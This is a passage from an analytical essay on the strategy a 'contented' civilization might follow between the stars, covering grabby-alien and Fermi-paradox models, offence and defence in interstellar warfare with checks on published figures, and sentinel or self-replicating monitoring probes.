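We can learn less from the model about "quiet" civilizations, which don't spread. These include contented civilizations, which might still be dangerous neighbours. If one quiet civilization in R turns grabby, R would have to exceed ten thousand for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, R would have to exceed ten million, assuming that quiet civilizations last a million years. A Twitter poll by one of the authors gave a median guess of 2.5 for humanity's R. Anyone who thinks humanity has a decent chance of expanding should therefore expect few neighbours.

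### Whether anyone is there at all

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord ask in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) how surprised we should be to see no aliens. People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors such as the rate of star formation and the share of habitable planets that develop life. Multiplying a single best guess for each factor gives a number that doesn't show how uncertain the guesses are.

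"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example with nine invented factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the averages gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

The real uncertainties are much larger, especially for the origin of life, where Sandberg and colleagues think the plausible rates span at least 200 orders of magnitude. Their simulation gives an average of 27 million detectable civilizations per galaxy but a median of 0.32. Before accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilizations, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second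 to between 39% and 85%. The high values depend on the assumption that older civilizations would have settled the galaxy by now, and the low ones are based only on searches for signals from nearby stars.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) objects that humanity's existence is evidence against any model that makes even one civilization in the observable universe very unlikely. On this argument, we may still be alone in the galaxy but are probably not alone in the observable universe. The paper acknowledges that philosophers and statisticians dispute whether such evidence counts.

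Sandberg and colleagues leave a good chance that no aliens will ever come, while Hanson and colleagues expect them eventually. This disagreement matters a great deal for the distant future but very little for the next million years, because neither result gives much reason to expect an expanding civilization among the nearest stars.

### Doubts about the model

The exponent is the easiest part of the grabby aliens model to dispute. In 2021 Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea of hard steps, but Mills and colleagues have since published one. They argue that the supposed hard steps may have had to wait for the right environment, such as enough oxygen in the air, and then happened fairly readily. A step may look unique because the first species to take it crowded out later ones, or because rival lineages died out without leaving fossils. They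 do not claim to have disproved hard steps. If they are right, intelligent life should be more common than Carter thought, which would make it harder to explain why we have seen no sign of it.

The model in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) leaves out hard steps. Its parameters are the constant rate at which galaxies produce expanders, the expanders' speed, and the earliest date they can start. If expanders move at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one for every million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one per billion is enough. The filled share is 1 − e^(−Kλ), where λ is the rate and K depends on the speed and the starting date, so a tenfold increase in the rate takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full.

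The fact that we are not inside anyone's territory may not mean that expanders are rare, because observers like us can arise only in the gaps and would find themselves in one even if expanders held nearly everything else. Kipping shows that estimates of how much expanders hold depend on how one reasons about one's own existence. If universes with more observers deserve more weight, the most favoured universe is about 63% full. Kipping admits that there is no settled theory of such reasoning, and his model also ignores expanders that stop or die out. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) adds that a nearly full universe with an empty patch around us fits poorly with the principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere.

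The speed estimate assumes that expanders are easy to see, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes. An infrared search found no obvious case of a civilization turning most of a galaxy's starlight into waste heat, but it would have missed machines that use little energy. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expanders are not visible, the sky gives no information about their speed. In their model, however, halving the speed also halves the distances between expanders, so slower, quiet expanders would be closer but would arrive at the same time.

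The most worrying possibility for a civilization content with one star system is that rivals are already nearby and hiding. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that species which advertise themselves may tend to get wiped out, and that others may keep quiet because they fear this. If so, a silent sky is not evidence that rivals are rare. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is, but the possibility of hidden rivals is a questionable reason to claim more systems, because doing so would make the civilization easier to notice.

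### Which dangers are close enough to matter

| Rival | Earliest likely arrival | If the civilization claims no systems |
|---|---|---|
| Faction at home | About 50 to 115 years after its first launch | The danger remains |
| Breakaway colony | Centuries to millennia after its founding | There are no colonies to break away |
| Life on a nearby planet | Millions of years, more likely hundreds of millions | The danger remains |
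| Alien expander | 1% chance of a meeting within 6 to 19 million years, by the figures of Hanson and colleagues | It arrives at least twice as late |
| Hidden aliens nearby | Unknown | The civilization is harder to notice |

If the 1% chance were spread evenly over 19 million years, the risk of meeting an alien expander would be about one in two million per thousand years. With the faster set of parameters, it would be about one in 600,000. A civilization that waited a thousand years to claim neighbouring star systems would lose almost no protection, and it would know more by then. The difference between one defended system and a dozen might also not matter to an expander with 100,000 galaxies.

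Armstrong and Sandberg draw the opposite conclusion from how few resources probes require. They argue that a civilization might be happy to leave the universe empty but unwilling to let others take it, and that since others would reason the same way, grabbing it first always minimises the risk. Their argument leaves out any danger from the probes themselves. It also gives little reason to hurry when nobody else is likely to arrive for millions of years.

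If aliens are as rare as the model suggests, the near-term case for claiming neighbouring systems rests on rivals from home. Among these, only the factions could justify the first claim, because a civilization without colonies has nothing to fear from them.

Claiming nearby systems would give some protection against a faction. If the civilization held everything within 20 light years, a faction travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need at least 430 years, instead of 115, to settle further out, build up and return. But the faction could still leave, and Armstrong and Sandberg think a government determined to prevent every escape would have to station "police probes" across most of the universe, even if it had no other use for that space.

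A contented civilization would not need to go that far, since a group that flees and never comes back does it no harm. It could also watch the launchers at home, which would be hard to hide if they used more energy than humanity consumed in 2022. A government that could not do this would probably find it even harder to control outposts around other stars, where its orders would take at least four years to arrive.

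## Attack and defence between star systems

When a contented civilization meets an expander, the expander will probably hold far more star systems. Whether a few extra systems would help the civilization then depends on the offence–defence balance. Nobody has fought an interstellar war, so estimates of this balance have to come from physics. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) gives one of the few detailed estimates. Millidge is an AI researcher and warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about particular points.

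### A war between two galaxies

Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy has a single civilization that uses the energy of all the galaxy's stars and has every technology that known physics allows. The two sides are about equally strong. He considers three weapons and the best response to each.

The fastest weapon is light. Solar collectors around each star in a galaxy would power a laser, and all the lasers would fire at the same point. Millidge thinks they could put 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide. The victims would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. If the target is 2.5 million light years away, the attacker sees it as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker's information is five million years old when the beam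 hits. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit anyway, but a habitat that changes course now and then could be almost anywhere. The defender should therefore draw the hydrogen out of its stars, share it among billions of moving habitats that run on fusion, and treat anything on a fixed orbit as expendable.

Relativistic projectiles can hit moving targets because they carry sensors and small engines to correct their course as they approach. However, they are slower than light, and the defender doesn't have to destroy them. Using a laser to blind a projectile or push it slightly sideways is enough, since space is so empty that a projectile off course will almost certainly hit nothing. Defenders could also spread dust along the likely approaches, which would damage projectiles and make them glow.

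An invasion fleet has to stop when it arrives. If it brakes with rockets, the exhaust points straight at the defenders, and Millidge expects them to see it for thousands of years. Braking also takes a great deal of fuel. By the rocket formula that gave a factor of 2.3 at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship that uses a fusion rocket to brake from nine tenths of the speed of light must start braking at about 240,000 times the weight of its payload. The survivors would arrive without any industry in a galaxy whose owners had already taken all the easy resources. Millidge therefore places invasion at the end of the war, when self-replicating probes might settle in the wreckage and build lasers close enough to their targets to aim with information only centuries old.

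He concludes that defence wins if the defender is prepared and dispersed, because the attacker would use more resources over millions or even billions of years than it gained from the conquered galaxy. He allows that an attacker that hated the other side might accept this loss, and that a young civilization still clustered around its stars could lose nearly everything in one surprise attack. Dispersal also makes habitats less energy-efficient, and minds spread over a large volume think more slowly.

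For a contented civilization, this advice is a reason not to claim other stars. In the war Millidge describes, stars are the easiest targets, and the defender is protected by having a large number of moving habitats, which one planetary system could supply. If ordinary hydrogen fusion works, the hydrogen in Jupiter alone would give thirty billion people 75 gigajoules each per year, a comfortable level of energy use, for about 4 × 10²⁰ years.

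Wiblin retold the argument in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours. He adds that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that humanity is at its most vulnerable while it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. Several people who commented on his version were unconvinced:

- One asked whether an attacker could hide its projectiles or fleets. Millidge discusses this and thinks that detection favours the defender, though he does not consider it guaranteed.
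- The same commenter suggested that a civilization a billion years ahead of its victim could win by sheer numbers. This is a good objection, because Millidge assumes two sides of similar strength.
- Light sails might let a fleet brake without a bright exhaust. Millidge's answer for magnetic sails is that the drag itself gives off radiation.
- Wormholes or travel faster than light would overturn the whole analysis, as Millidge himself says.
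- Another commenter compared the essay to early ideas about aircraft, which people imagined as ships in the sky, and doubted that a civilization so advanced would still rely on lasers, bullets and rockets.

### Checking the figures

Millidge says his combined laser would deliver Earth's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to blow the planet apart, in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin says "a few microseconds". Delivering 10³² joules at 10³⁵ watts would actually take a millisecond, but the planet would still be destroyed.

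The size of the laser is a more serious problem. A beam of light spreads as it travels, and a wider aperture (the mirror, lens or array that sends it out) spreads it less. Kurzgesagt's *Sources*, the notes behind an animated video about interstellar war, gives the formula

spot width = (4/π) × wavelength × distance / aperture

Focusing light with a wavelength of one micrometre to a spot 300 km wide at 2.5 million light years needs an aperture of about 10¹¹ metres, or 100 million km, which is two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge writes of apertures thousands of kilometres across, which is inconsistent with his own figure for telescopes. He says that resolving one kilometre in Andromeda takes an instrument about 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. Scaled to 300 km, the instrument would still be a third as wide as that distance.

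*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of the essay, identifies the mistake but overcorrects. The critic calls for an aperture of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which would focus the beam to a spot 30 to 300 metres wide.

A planet would still be vulnerable after this correction. With an aperture of 5,000 km, the spot would be six million kilometres wide and most of the light would miss, but Earth would absorb 10³² joules from a 10³⁵-watt beam in less than four minutes. Millidge's civilizations already have swarms of collectors around Sun-like stars, and an array 100 million km across would fit inside one. The correction mainly undermines his claim that the weapon would need only modest equipment.

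Millidge suggests hiding important structures behind a black hole, but the critic replies that this may be one of the worst places to hide, because a black hole bends passing light and concentrates it on the far side. The critic also says that lasers spread across a galaxy cannot coordinate during a battle, because signals between them take up to 100,000 years. This objection seems less damaging, since the attacker could fix the firing times long in advance.

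### Neighbouring stars

A contented civilization is more likely to fight a neighbour or its own former colony than another galaxy, and the numbers are very different at ten light years. The table assumes a wavelength of one micrometre and a 300 km spot. The last two rows describe a habitat in open space that changed its velocity by one metre per second, in a direction the attacker doesn't know, just after the light used for aiming left it.

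| | 10 light years | 2.5 million light years |
|---|---|---|
| Aperture needed | 400 km | 100 million km |
| Age of the aiming information at impact | 20 years | 5 million years |
| How far the habitat may have drifted | 630,000 km | 160 billion km |
| Spots needed to cover every possible position | 18 million | 10¹⁸ |

Focusing is no longer difficult for the attacker. A 400 km mirror would melt under the power of a star, so a real weapon would be much wider than this minimum and could focus even more tightly.

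Evasion is harder too. If the attacker spread the whole output of a Sun-like star over every position the habitat might have reached in 20 years, the light would still be over 200,000 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. To reduce it to ten times sunlight on Earth, about what Mercury receives at its closest to the Sun, the habitat would have to change speed by about 150 metres per second. A spacecraft could do this easily, but a planet could not. If the attacker wanted to hit a thousand habitats on separate courses at once, each would need to change speed by only about 5 metres per second to dilute the light as much.

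Millidge accepts that war between neighbouring systems is "much more finely balanced" than war between galaxies, though he thinks the defender keeps a small advantage if it disperses in the same way. A civilization that lives on a planet and has neighbours therefore cannot conclude from a result about galaxies that it is safe.

Kurzgesagt describes fictional aliens 42 light years from Earth who power a laser by collecting 1% of the light of a dim star, about 10²⁴ watts. The laser, focused on the whole disc of the Earth, would be about three million times as intense as sunlight. It would kill everything within a day, as the planet's rotation brought each side into the beam. That day's attack would use less energy than the Sun emits in four minutes.

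Shielding a planet against this would be a huge project, but it might be feasible. If each kilogram of rock took 10 million joules to boil away, a shield that absorbed the beam would lose about an eighth of the Moon's mass in a day. It would have to be in place before the attack, on the side of the planet facing the beam. Against Millidge's galactic laser, the same shield would lose more than 400 times the mass of the Sun.

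Kurzgesagt's aliens can also send 1,000 antimatter rockets, each carrying a 300 kg projectile, at 99.9999996% of the speed of light. One hit would release as much energy as the asteroid impact that helped end the age of the dinosaurs. Kurzgesagt says the aliens could make the antimatter in 102.5 days, but that figure is based on a projectile of one kilogram per rocket. At 300 kg, making the antimatter would take their collectors' entire output for about 84 years. The laser does the same damage with a tiny fraction of that energy. Firing the projectiles from a launcher that stayed at home would also take far less energy than using rockets, if anyone could build one that reached such speeds.

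An invasion would be even less practical. At a quarter of the speed of light, a fleet would need 168 years to reach Earth, and its planners' latest view of the planet at departure would already be 42 years old. Kurzgesagt compares this to preparing for the armies of 1813 and meeting those of 2023.

The aliens' last weapon is a beam of electrons with 10²⁰ electronvolts of energy each. Time passes so slowly for such fast particles that the beam would hardly spread on the way. But the weapon probably doesn't work between stars, because the galaxy's magnetic field, which the notes leave out, would make the electrons radiate away their energy and bend them away from the target. In a typical field of three microgauss, they would lose half their energy in about five days, and the trip takes 42 years.

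### What it takes to deflect a projectile

The best available estimate of the defender's advantage comes from comparing the energy needed to launch a projectile with the energy needed to push it aside. The critic in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that a heavy projectile takes more than a small push to deflect. To move a million-tonne projectile travelling at nine tenths of the speed of light 100 km sideways over the last light-hour of its flight, the defender must give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second. The critic estimates that this would take about 10²⁰ joules of laser energy, a sixth of the energy humanity consumed in 2022.

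Launching the projectile takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, over a million times that much energy, so the critic's example supports Millidge's case.

The example favours the defender in one respect, because it ignores how long the defender takes to see the projectile. If the projectile comes into view a light-hour away, its light takes an hour to arrive, and by then the projectile is less than seven minutes from impact. The defender's laser needs another three minutes to reach it. The defender must therefore push the projectile much harder, and harder still if the target is a whole planet. The table uses the critic's ratio of energy to sideways speed.

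| Target | Sideways speed needed | Defender's energy (joules) | Launch energy divided by defender's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, pushed for the whole last light-hour | 25 m/s | 10²⁰ | 1,200,000 |
| Habitat, projectile first seen a light-hour away | 475 m/s | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 60,000 |
| Earth-sized planet, projectile first seen a light-hour away | 30 km/s | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1,000 |

These ratios hold for projectiles from any distance, because the defence takes place close to home, and of any mass, because both energies grow in proportion to it. Splitting one large projectile into a million small ones saves the attacker no energy by this measure, but it forces the defender to find and hit every one. The ratios leave out energy wasted at launch, which would favour the defender further if counted, and any steering by the projectile to get back on course, which would favour the attacker.

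### When numbers beat a good defence

Let k be the attacker's spending per unit of the defender's, the same ratio as b in the earlier model of defenders who stay on Earth. If both sides spend everything they have, an expander can overpower a defender with n systems once it holds more than about k × n of them. Against an expander with a billion systems, the defender needs the following number:

| k | Systems the defender needs |
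|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

To be safe, a civilization needs k to be at least a billion if it has one system, or at least ten million if it has 100. Claiming 99 more systems therefore changes the outcome only if k is between those two numbers. The best ratio in the deflection table is about a million, so even 100 systems would not be enough.

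The model overstates the expander's advantage by treating its billion systems as one army. Near the Sun, a billion systems would fill a sphere about 4,000 light years in radius, so weapons from the edge would have to set out thousands of years before those from nearby to arrive at the same time. Distance does not protect the defender from lasers, though. A laser aperture less than 4,000 km wide would produce an Earth-sized spot from 4,000 light years away, but it would have to be wider to survive a star's power.

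Extra systems help much more against a rival of moderate size. If a breakaway colony holds ten systems and k is 3, the defender needs four systems to be safe. This may be the strongest argument for claiming systems only for the strength they add, but it applies only if the rival has already been allowed to grow to ten.

### Whether conquest would pay

An expander that could win a war might still decide that it wasn't worth fighting. Suppose the defender spends 2% of its resources on defence and k is 100. The attacker must then spend twice the defender's total resources to win, which is twice what it would capture. The defender's size makes no difference, because its defences and its value to the attacker grow together, so by this reasoning a single system can deter a greedy neighbour as well as a thousand systems can.

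The result depends heavily on what "2% of what it holds" means. The Sun has about five billion years left. If a civilization used 2% of the Sun's output for defence for a million years, that would total only 20,000 years of output. With k at 100, an attacker could overcome those defences with two million years' worth of output and gain almost five billion, about 2,500 times what it used. Conquest would stop yielding a net gain only if k were about 250,000, or if the defender could draw on a large store of fuel once the war began. The attacker would gain less if the fighting ruined the system, as Kurzgesagt's weapons would.

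An attacker that acts out of hatred or fear also cares little about how many resources the attack uses. An expander that regards the contented civilization as a future threat might be willing to eliminate it even if the attack used twice the resources that the civilization's star would provide.

Distance may remove some of the reasons to fight. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points to Bolivia and Bhutan, which presumably never go to war because they have almost nothing to do with each other. It also mentions a theory that barriers such as the Amazon have kept South American states at peace by making war difficult and leaving them little to quarrel over. The same might be true of settlements around different stars. But hostile information could harm a settlement that is safe from physical attack. It travels at the speed of light and takes very little energy to send, so k could be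 below one for such an attack. Millidge, however, expects cyberwarfare between advanced civilizations to favour the defender, because breaking a good cipher takes far more work than using it.

### Soft targets and chain reactions

A defender may not be able to disperse without giving up a large share of its output. The most efficient large structures, such as collectors around a star, may be too big to change course quickly. The defender would then have to choose between a vulnerable economy and a much less productive one, even if the defence itself took little energy. That loss would matter greatly to a civilization with unbounded values. For a contented one, the difficulty would more likely be that its people don't want to leave their planet.

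Destructive chain reactions would be worse, because an attacker who could make a star explode or collapse into a black hole could destroy a system with far less energy than the system contained. Nobody knows how to do either to a star like the Sun. A supernova could endanger planets tens of light years away, so neighbouring colonies might not be much of a backup. In the most extreme case, an attacker would trigger a collapse of the vacuum, a shift of space itself to a lower energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Neither dispersal nor extra systems would help against that, although the attacker would probably die as well.

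### Lessons from Earth orbit

Armed forces have real experience of space only near Earth, and some military theorists believe that offence has the advantage there. On land, a defender can use nearby supplies, hiding places and fortifications, while an attacker weakens as it advances. In orbit, everyone can see everything, there is nowhere to dig in, and an attacker doesn't weaken in the same way. CGSR (2025), from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports a related view from a workshop: advantage in space comes from agility, deception and speed rather than mass and depth, and the United States should try to seize the initiative. This would make a buffer zone less useful, since it protects a defender by providing depth.

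Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* takes the opposite position, arguing that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance decisively towards defence because no single satellite matters much. Such constellations apply Millidge's advice on a small scale, and CGSR's call for vehicles that can manoeuvre and refuel matches Millidge's advice to stay mobile.

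Townsend (2018), in *Space*, describes how beliefs about offence and defence in orbit determine doctrine, doctrine determines what armed forces buy, and those purchases reinforce the original beliefs. A civilization that decided early that attack was stronger might fill its outposts with weapons, giving its neighbours reason to reach the same conclusion.

War in orbit is a poor model for war between stars in one way, because a missile in orbit arrives within minutes or hours and a defender can react to what it sees. It is a better model for attacks on a civilization that stays on its planets, because a planet, like a satellite without fuel, follows a path that an enemy can calculate years in advance.

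## Sentinel probes and monitoring networks

A civilization that stays on its planets is an easy target, but it might be able to protect itself by sending out machines without any settlers. These sentinels could have one of three jobs:

- A watching sentinel observes and reports home, and does nothing else.
- An intercepting sentinel also attacks objects that are heading for the home system.
- A policing sentinel stops anyone from building in a system that nobody has settled.

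### How much warning a sentinel gives

Suppose a sentinel is D light years from home and sees an object pass on its way there at a fraction b of the speed of light. The object needs D/b years to reach home, and the sentinel's radio message needs D years. The warning time is the difference:

D/b − D = D(1/b − 1) years

| Speed of the object | Sentinel at 4.2 light years | Sentinel at 10 light years | Sentinel at 100 light years |
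|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 38 years | 90 years | 900 years |
| 50% | 4.2 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 90% | 5.6 months | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| 99% | 15 days | 37 days | 1 year |
| Laser beam | None | None | None |

These are the best cases, in which the object passes right by the sentinel and the sentinel recognises it at once.

A sentinel helps only because it is closer to the objects it watches for. An object looks 10,000 times as bright from a tenth of a light year away as from ten light years, so a telescope at home would need a mirror 100 times as wide as the sentinel's to collect as much light. A good enough telescope at home would give at least as early a warning, because the object's light reaches home no later than the sentinel's message.

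But a sentinel that can see only a tenth of a light year covers very little space. Surrounding the home system at a distance of ten light years would take at least 40,000 of them. If each could see a full light year, 400 might be enough. Only about ten star systems lie within ten light years, so a sentinel in each would leave gaps several light years wide. To spot approaching objects, a contented civilization would probably do better to build enormous telescopes at home.

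### What it would see and what it would miss

Spacecraft are easiest to see when their engines are running. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025) write in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* that the light human spacecraft are known to produce themselves comes mainly from communication lasers and thrusters. A ship that has finished accelerating and sends no messages produces almost no light of its own.

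If a ship with a front of 100 square metres coasts at a tenth of the speed of light through gas with one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, the collisions heat it by about 2.3 kilowatts. A telescope the size of the James Webb Space Telescope, a tenth of a light year away, would catch roughly one photon of that heat every twelve days. A reactor would make the ship brighter, but a projectile doesn't need a reactor.

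Braking is much more conspicuous. If a 1,000-tonne ship used a fusion rocket to stop from the same speed over one year, its exhaust would carry about 27 terawatts, more than the 19 terawatts that humanity used in 2022. But a ship bound for the home system would brake only at the end of its journey, giving about 11 months' warning, and a projectile would never brake.

Sentinels are most useful against a rival that settles nearby before it attacks. The faction in the earlier example, which settles at Proxima and returns at a tenth of the speed of light, would arrive 73 years after landing there. A report from a sentinel at Proxima could arrive 4.2 years after the landing, leaving 69 years to prepare. If the faction returned at half the speed of light, about 35 years would remain.

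Building on that scale would be hard to hide from a sentinel in the same system, because it would produce waste heat and heaps of mined rock. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) suggests that nuclear power could also leave unusual isotopes over a wide area. A small, inactive probe would be much harder to find. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, points out that light probes need less fuel and that engineers have already made computers a cubic millimetre in size. A probe could also hibernate between periods of activity.

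### Bracewell's probes and the search for lurkers

The idea of sentinel probes is older than most of the literature on interstellar war. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell (1960) considered how an advanced civilization would look for others. He supposed that the nearest one was 100 light years away, with a thousand suitable stars in range. He doubted that it would run a thousand powerful transmitters for many years, and thought it more sensible to put a modest probe in orbit around each star, armoured against meteorites and powered by starlight. Each probe would listen for radio signals and report back by relay from star to star. Bracewell had friendly contact in mind, but the same probes would suit a civilization worried about threats equally well.

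The physicist James Benford calls a hidden probe of this kind a "Lurker". In *Looking for Lurkers* (2019), he argues that a good place for one would be an asteroid that shares Earth's orbit around the Sun. It would provide raw materials, an anchor, a hiding place, plenty of sunlight and a close view of Earth every year. However, such asteroids stay in step with Earth for only about 330,000 years on average. The main asteroid belt could hide a probe for tens or hundreds of millions of years, but it is colder, darker and much further away. Centauri Dreams' *Is ET Lurking in Our Cosmic Backyard?* (2021) gives Benford's later suggestion that civilizations might send probes when their own stars pass near the Sun. The probes could still be here long after they had stopped working or their makers had died out.

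If Benford is right, looking for alien sentinels in the Solar System is worthwhile even if nobody is transmitting. His *A Drake Equation for Alien Artifacts* (2021) proposes a way to compare such searches with listening for signals from other stars. Searches so far suggest that a sentinel could stay hidden very easily. According to Vidal and colleagues, spacecraft have mapped the Moon at a resolution of half a metre, but nobody has searched the images systematically for artefacts. The best maps of Mercury have a resolution of 250 metres, and those of the moons of Uranus about 10 kilometres.

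Optical searches near Earth in the early 1980s found no probes. More recently, Villarroel and others studied photographs of the sky that the Palomar Observatory took before the first satellite was launched. One from April 1950 shows nine points of light that are missing from a picture taken half an hour earlier. They might be flaws in the photographic plates or sunlight glinting off objects in orbit. Villarroel's group argues against flaws because such points seem rarer inside Earth's shadow, where there is no sunlight to reflect. Vidal and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Watters and others disputes this.

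Villarroel and colleagues have since searched Earth's shadow for flashes of light. Satellites and debris there cannot reflect direct sunlight, so a flash probably comes from something that makes its own light. They tested the method on images from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a telescope survey in California, and found flashes that weren't in any catalogue. These are only candidates, and the method can't detect a dead probe.

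Benford's favourite target was Kamo'oalewa, an asteroid that stays near Earth as both orbit the Sun. The Chinese spacecraft Tianwen-2 reached it in the summer of 2026. It is about 20 metres across and may be a piece of the Moon, though some evidence contradicts this (Cameron, 2026, *Chinese spacecraft beams back first image of Earth's "mini moon"*). According to Discover's *After a 620-Million-Mile Journey, China's Tianwen-2 Photographs Earth's Rare Quasi-Moon* (2026), it entered its present type of orbit only about a century ago and should leave in about 300 years. Such a short stay would make it an odd choice for a sentinel meant to last for millions of years. Tianwen-2 should bring back samples in 2027.

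### Sentinels that copy themselves

A civilization that wanted thousands of sentinels could let them build one another. Copying introduces errors, however, and an error might produce probes that take other probes apart for materials. Forgan tested this possibility as an explanation for the fact that we see no probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, adapted the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations of predators and prey. He placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy thought suitable for life and linked each to its neighbours so that probes could travel between them. Leaving out migration, the equations at each star are

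dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = eRP − mP

R is the number of original probes (the prey) and P the number of predators, both in thousands. K is the largest number of prey the system can support, g is the prey's growth rate, a is how quickly predators destroy prey, e is how quickly predators multiply by eating them, and m is the predators' death rate.

In Forgan's basic run, g = 0.6, a = 1.333, K = 20, and e and m are both 1, with time in millions of years. The populations rise and fall, then settle. Setting both rates of change to zero gives R = m/e = 1 and P = 0.43, so a system that could hold 20,000 original probes (the prey) ends up with about 1,000 of them and 430 predators. When Forgan let growth rates or capacities differ from star to star, the totals kept fluctuating, but large numbers of prey always survived. He concluded that predators do not explain why we see no probes.

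His result is less reassuring for anyone who depends on the probes. In the basic run, 95% of the potential sentinels are missing. The 1,000 left in each system might still be enough to keep watch, but every system would also contain hundreds of hostile machines, and the home system would be full of material for them.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object to Forgan's assumption that predator probes starve without prey, since a mutant probe could presumably still mine asteroids. When they let predators do this, the original probes die out and the mutants replace them. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that predators could never catch probes spreading outwards, because predators also have to stop to copy themselves. This limit would not protect sentinels,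 which stay in place.

An obvious precaution is a "kill code" that disables any probe whose copying errors exceed some limit. Chen and colleagues think this is risky. If a probe's ability to gather resources depended on its ability to recognise its own kind, a single mutation could affect both, perhaps producing predators that eat only the original probes. They recommend keeping the two systems separate and programming no kill code. But they want the probes to keep multiplying, and a contented civilization would not, so their advice hardly suits it.

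Sagan and Newman expected civilizations to avoid building self-replicating probes for reasons like these. Forgan doubts that a whole civilization would agree to this, since a small group with the right technology could build them anyway. If he is right, a ban would be less reliable, but a government could still decide not to use such probes for its own defence.

### Keeping watch for a million years

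Building every sentinel at home might be simpler. If each weighed 1,000 tonnes and lasted 1,000 years, a civilization could maintain Bracewell's thousand probes by launching one a year. If the probes traveled at a tenth of the speed of light and braked with fusion rockets, and the launcher wasted half its energy, each year's launch would use about as much energy as the Sun emits in five millionths of a second. Inspectors could check every new sentinel before it left, and errors would not build up from copy to copy.

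A civilization that relied on sentinel probes would have to send replacements early. If a sentinel 100 light years away failed, the civilization would learn of it a century later, and a new probe would need another 1,000 years to get there.

Building a sentinel that lasts even 1,000 years would be difficult. Centauri Dreams' *Immortal Interstellar Probes* notes that solid-state electronics often work for decades, but that interstellar missions will need electronics and power supplies that last for centuries or longer. Hibernation could help, since Vidal and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a device wears out ten times faster when running than when dormant. If so, a sentinel that could run continuously for 100 years would last about 920 years if it were awake one day in every hundred.

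A sentinel that was mostly dormant could still detect construction, which takes years, but it would do worse against fast projectiles. If it could detect objects up to a tenth of a light year away in every direction, a projectile at nine tenths of the speed of light would be in range for at most 81 days, so about one in five would pass while the sentinel was dormant.

The civilization also has to last. Bracewell calculated that if each suitable star took five billion years to produce an advanced community, and the galaxy had ten million such communities, they would survive for five million years on average. If there were only a thousand, the average would be about 500 years, which he thought too short for travel between them because the nearest would be 2,000 light years away. In that case a sentinel might easily still be working after the people it was protecting had died out.

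### Giving sentinels weapons

The main reason to arm a sentinel is that a projectile is much easier to deflect far from its target. A sentinel ten light years from an Earth-sized planet could make a projectile travelling at nine tenths of the speed of light miss by pushing it sideways at about two centimetres per second. Defenders who first saw the projectile a light-hour away would have to push it at 30 kilometres per second. But a projectile with a small engine could easily correct for the sentinel's push, so the sentinel would have to destroy it or wreck its steering.

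The sentinel would also have to decide on its own, because a reply from home, ten light years away, would take 20 years, and the projectile would hit home after 11. If a ship approached at a tenth of the speed of light, the sentinel would have time to ask, but its builders would have 90 years' warning and could deal with the ship themselves, perhaps with lasers.

An armed sentinel would therefore be most useful when it had the least time to be sure of its target, and people have wrongly suspected alien technology before. In the 1940s Mars's moon Phobos seemed to be accelerating in a way that gravity did not explain, and some astronomers later considered whether it might be artificial. A better analysis traced the effect to errors in the data. In 1974 a writer attributed strange radio echoes from the 1920s to a Bracewell probe, but the best explanation is now that the signals travelled along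 channels in Earth's magnetosphere. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) points out that natural objects from other systems and alien probes would both arrive on hyperbolic paths, which never close around the Sun, so this kind of orbit would not distinguish them.

Real attackers would be very rare. By the earlier estimate from the grabby aliens model, the chance of meeting an alien expander is about one in two million per thousand years. If a network raised one false alarm in that time, an alien expander would cause only about one alarm in two million. The false alarms would come from comets, scientific probes or refugees who did not intend to return. Factions from home may be a more common danger, but the home system could watch them leave.

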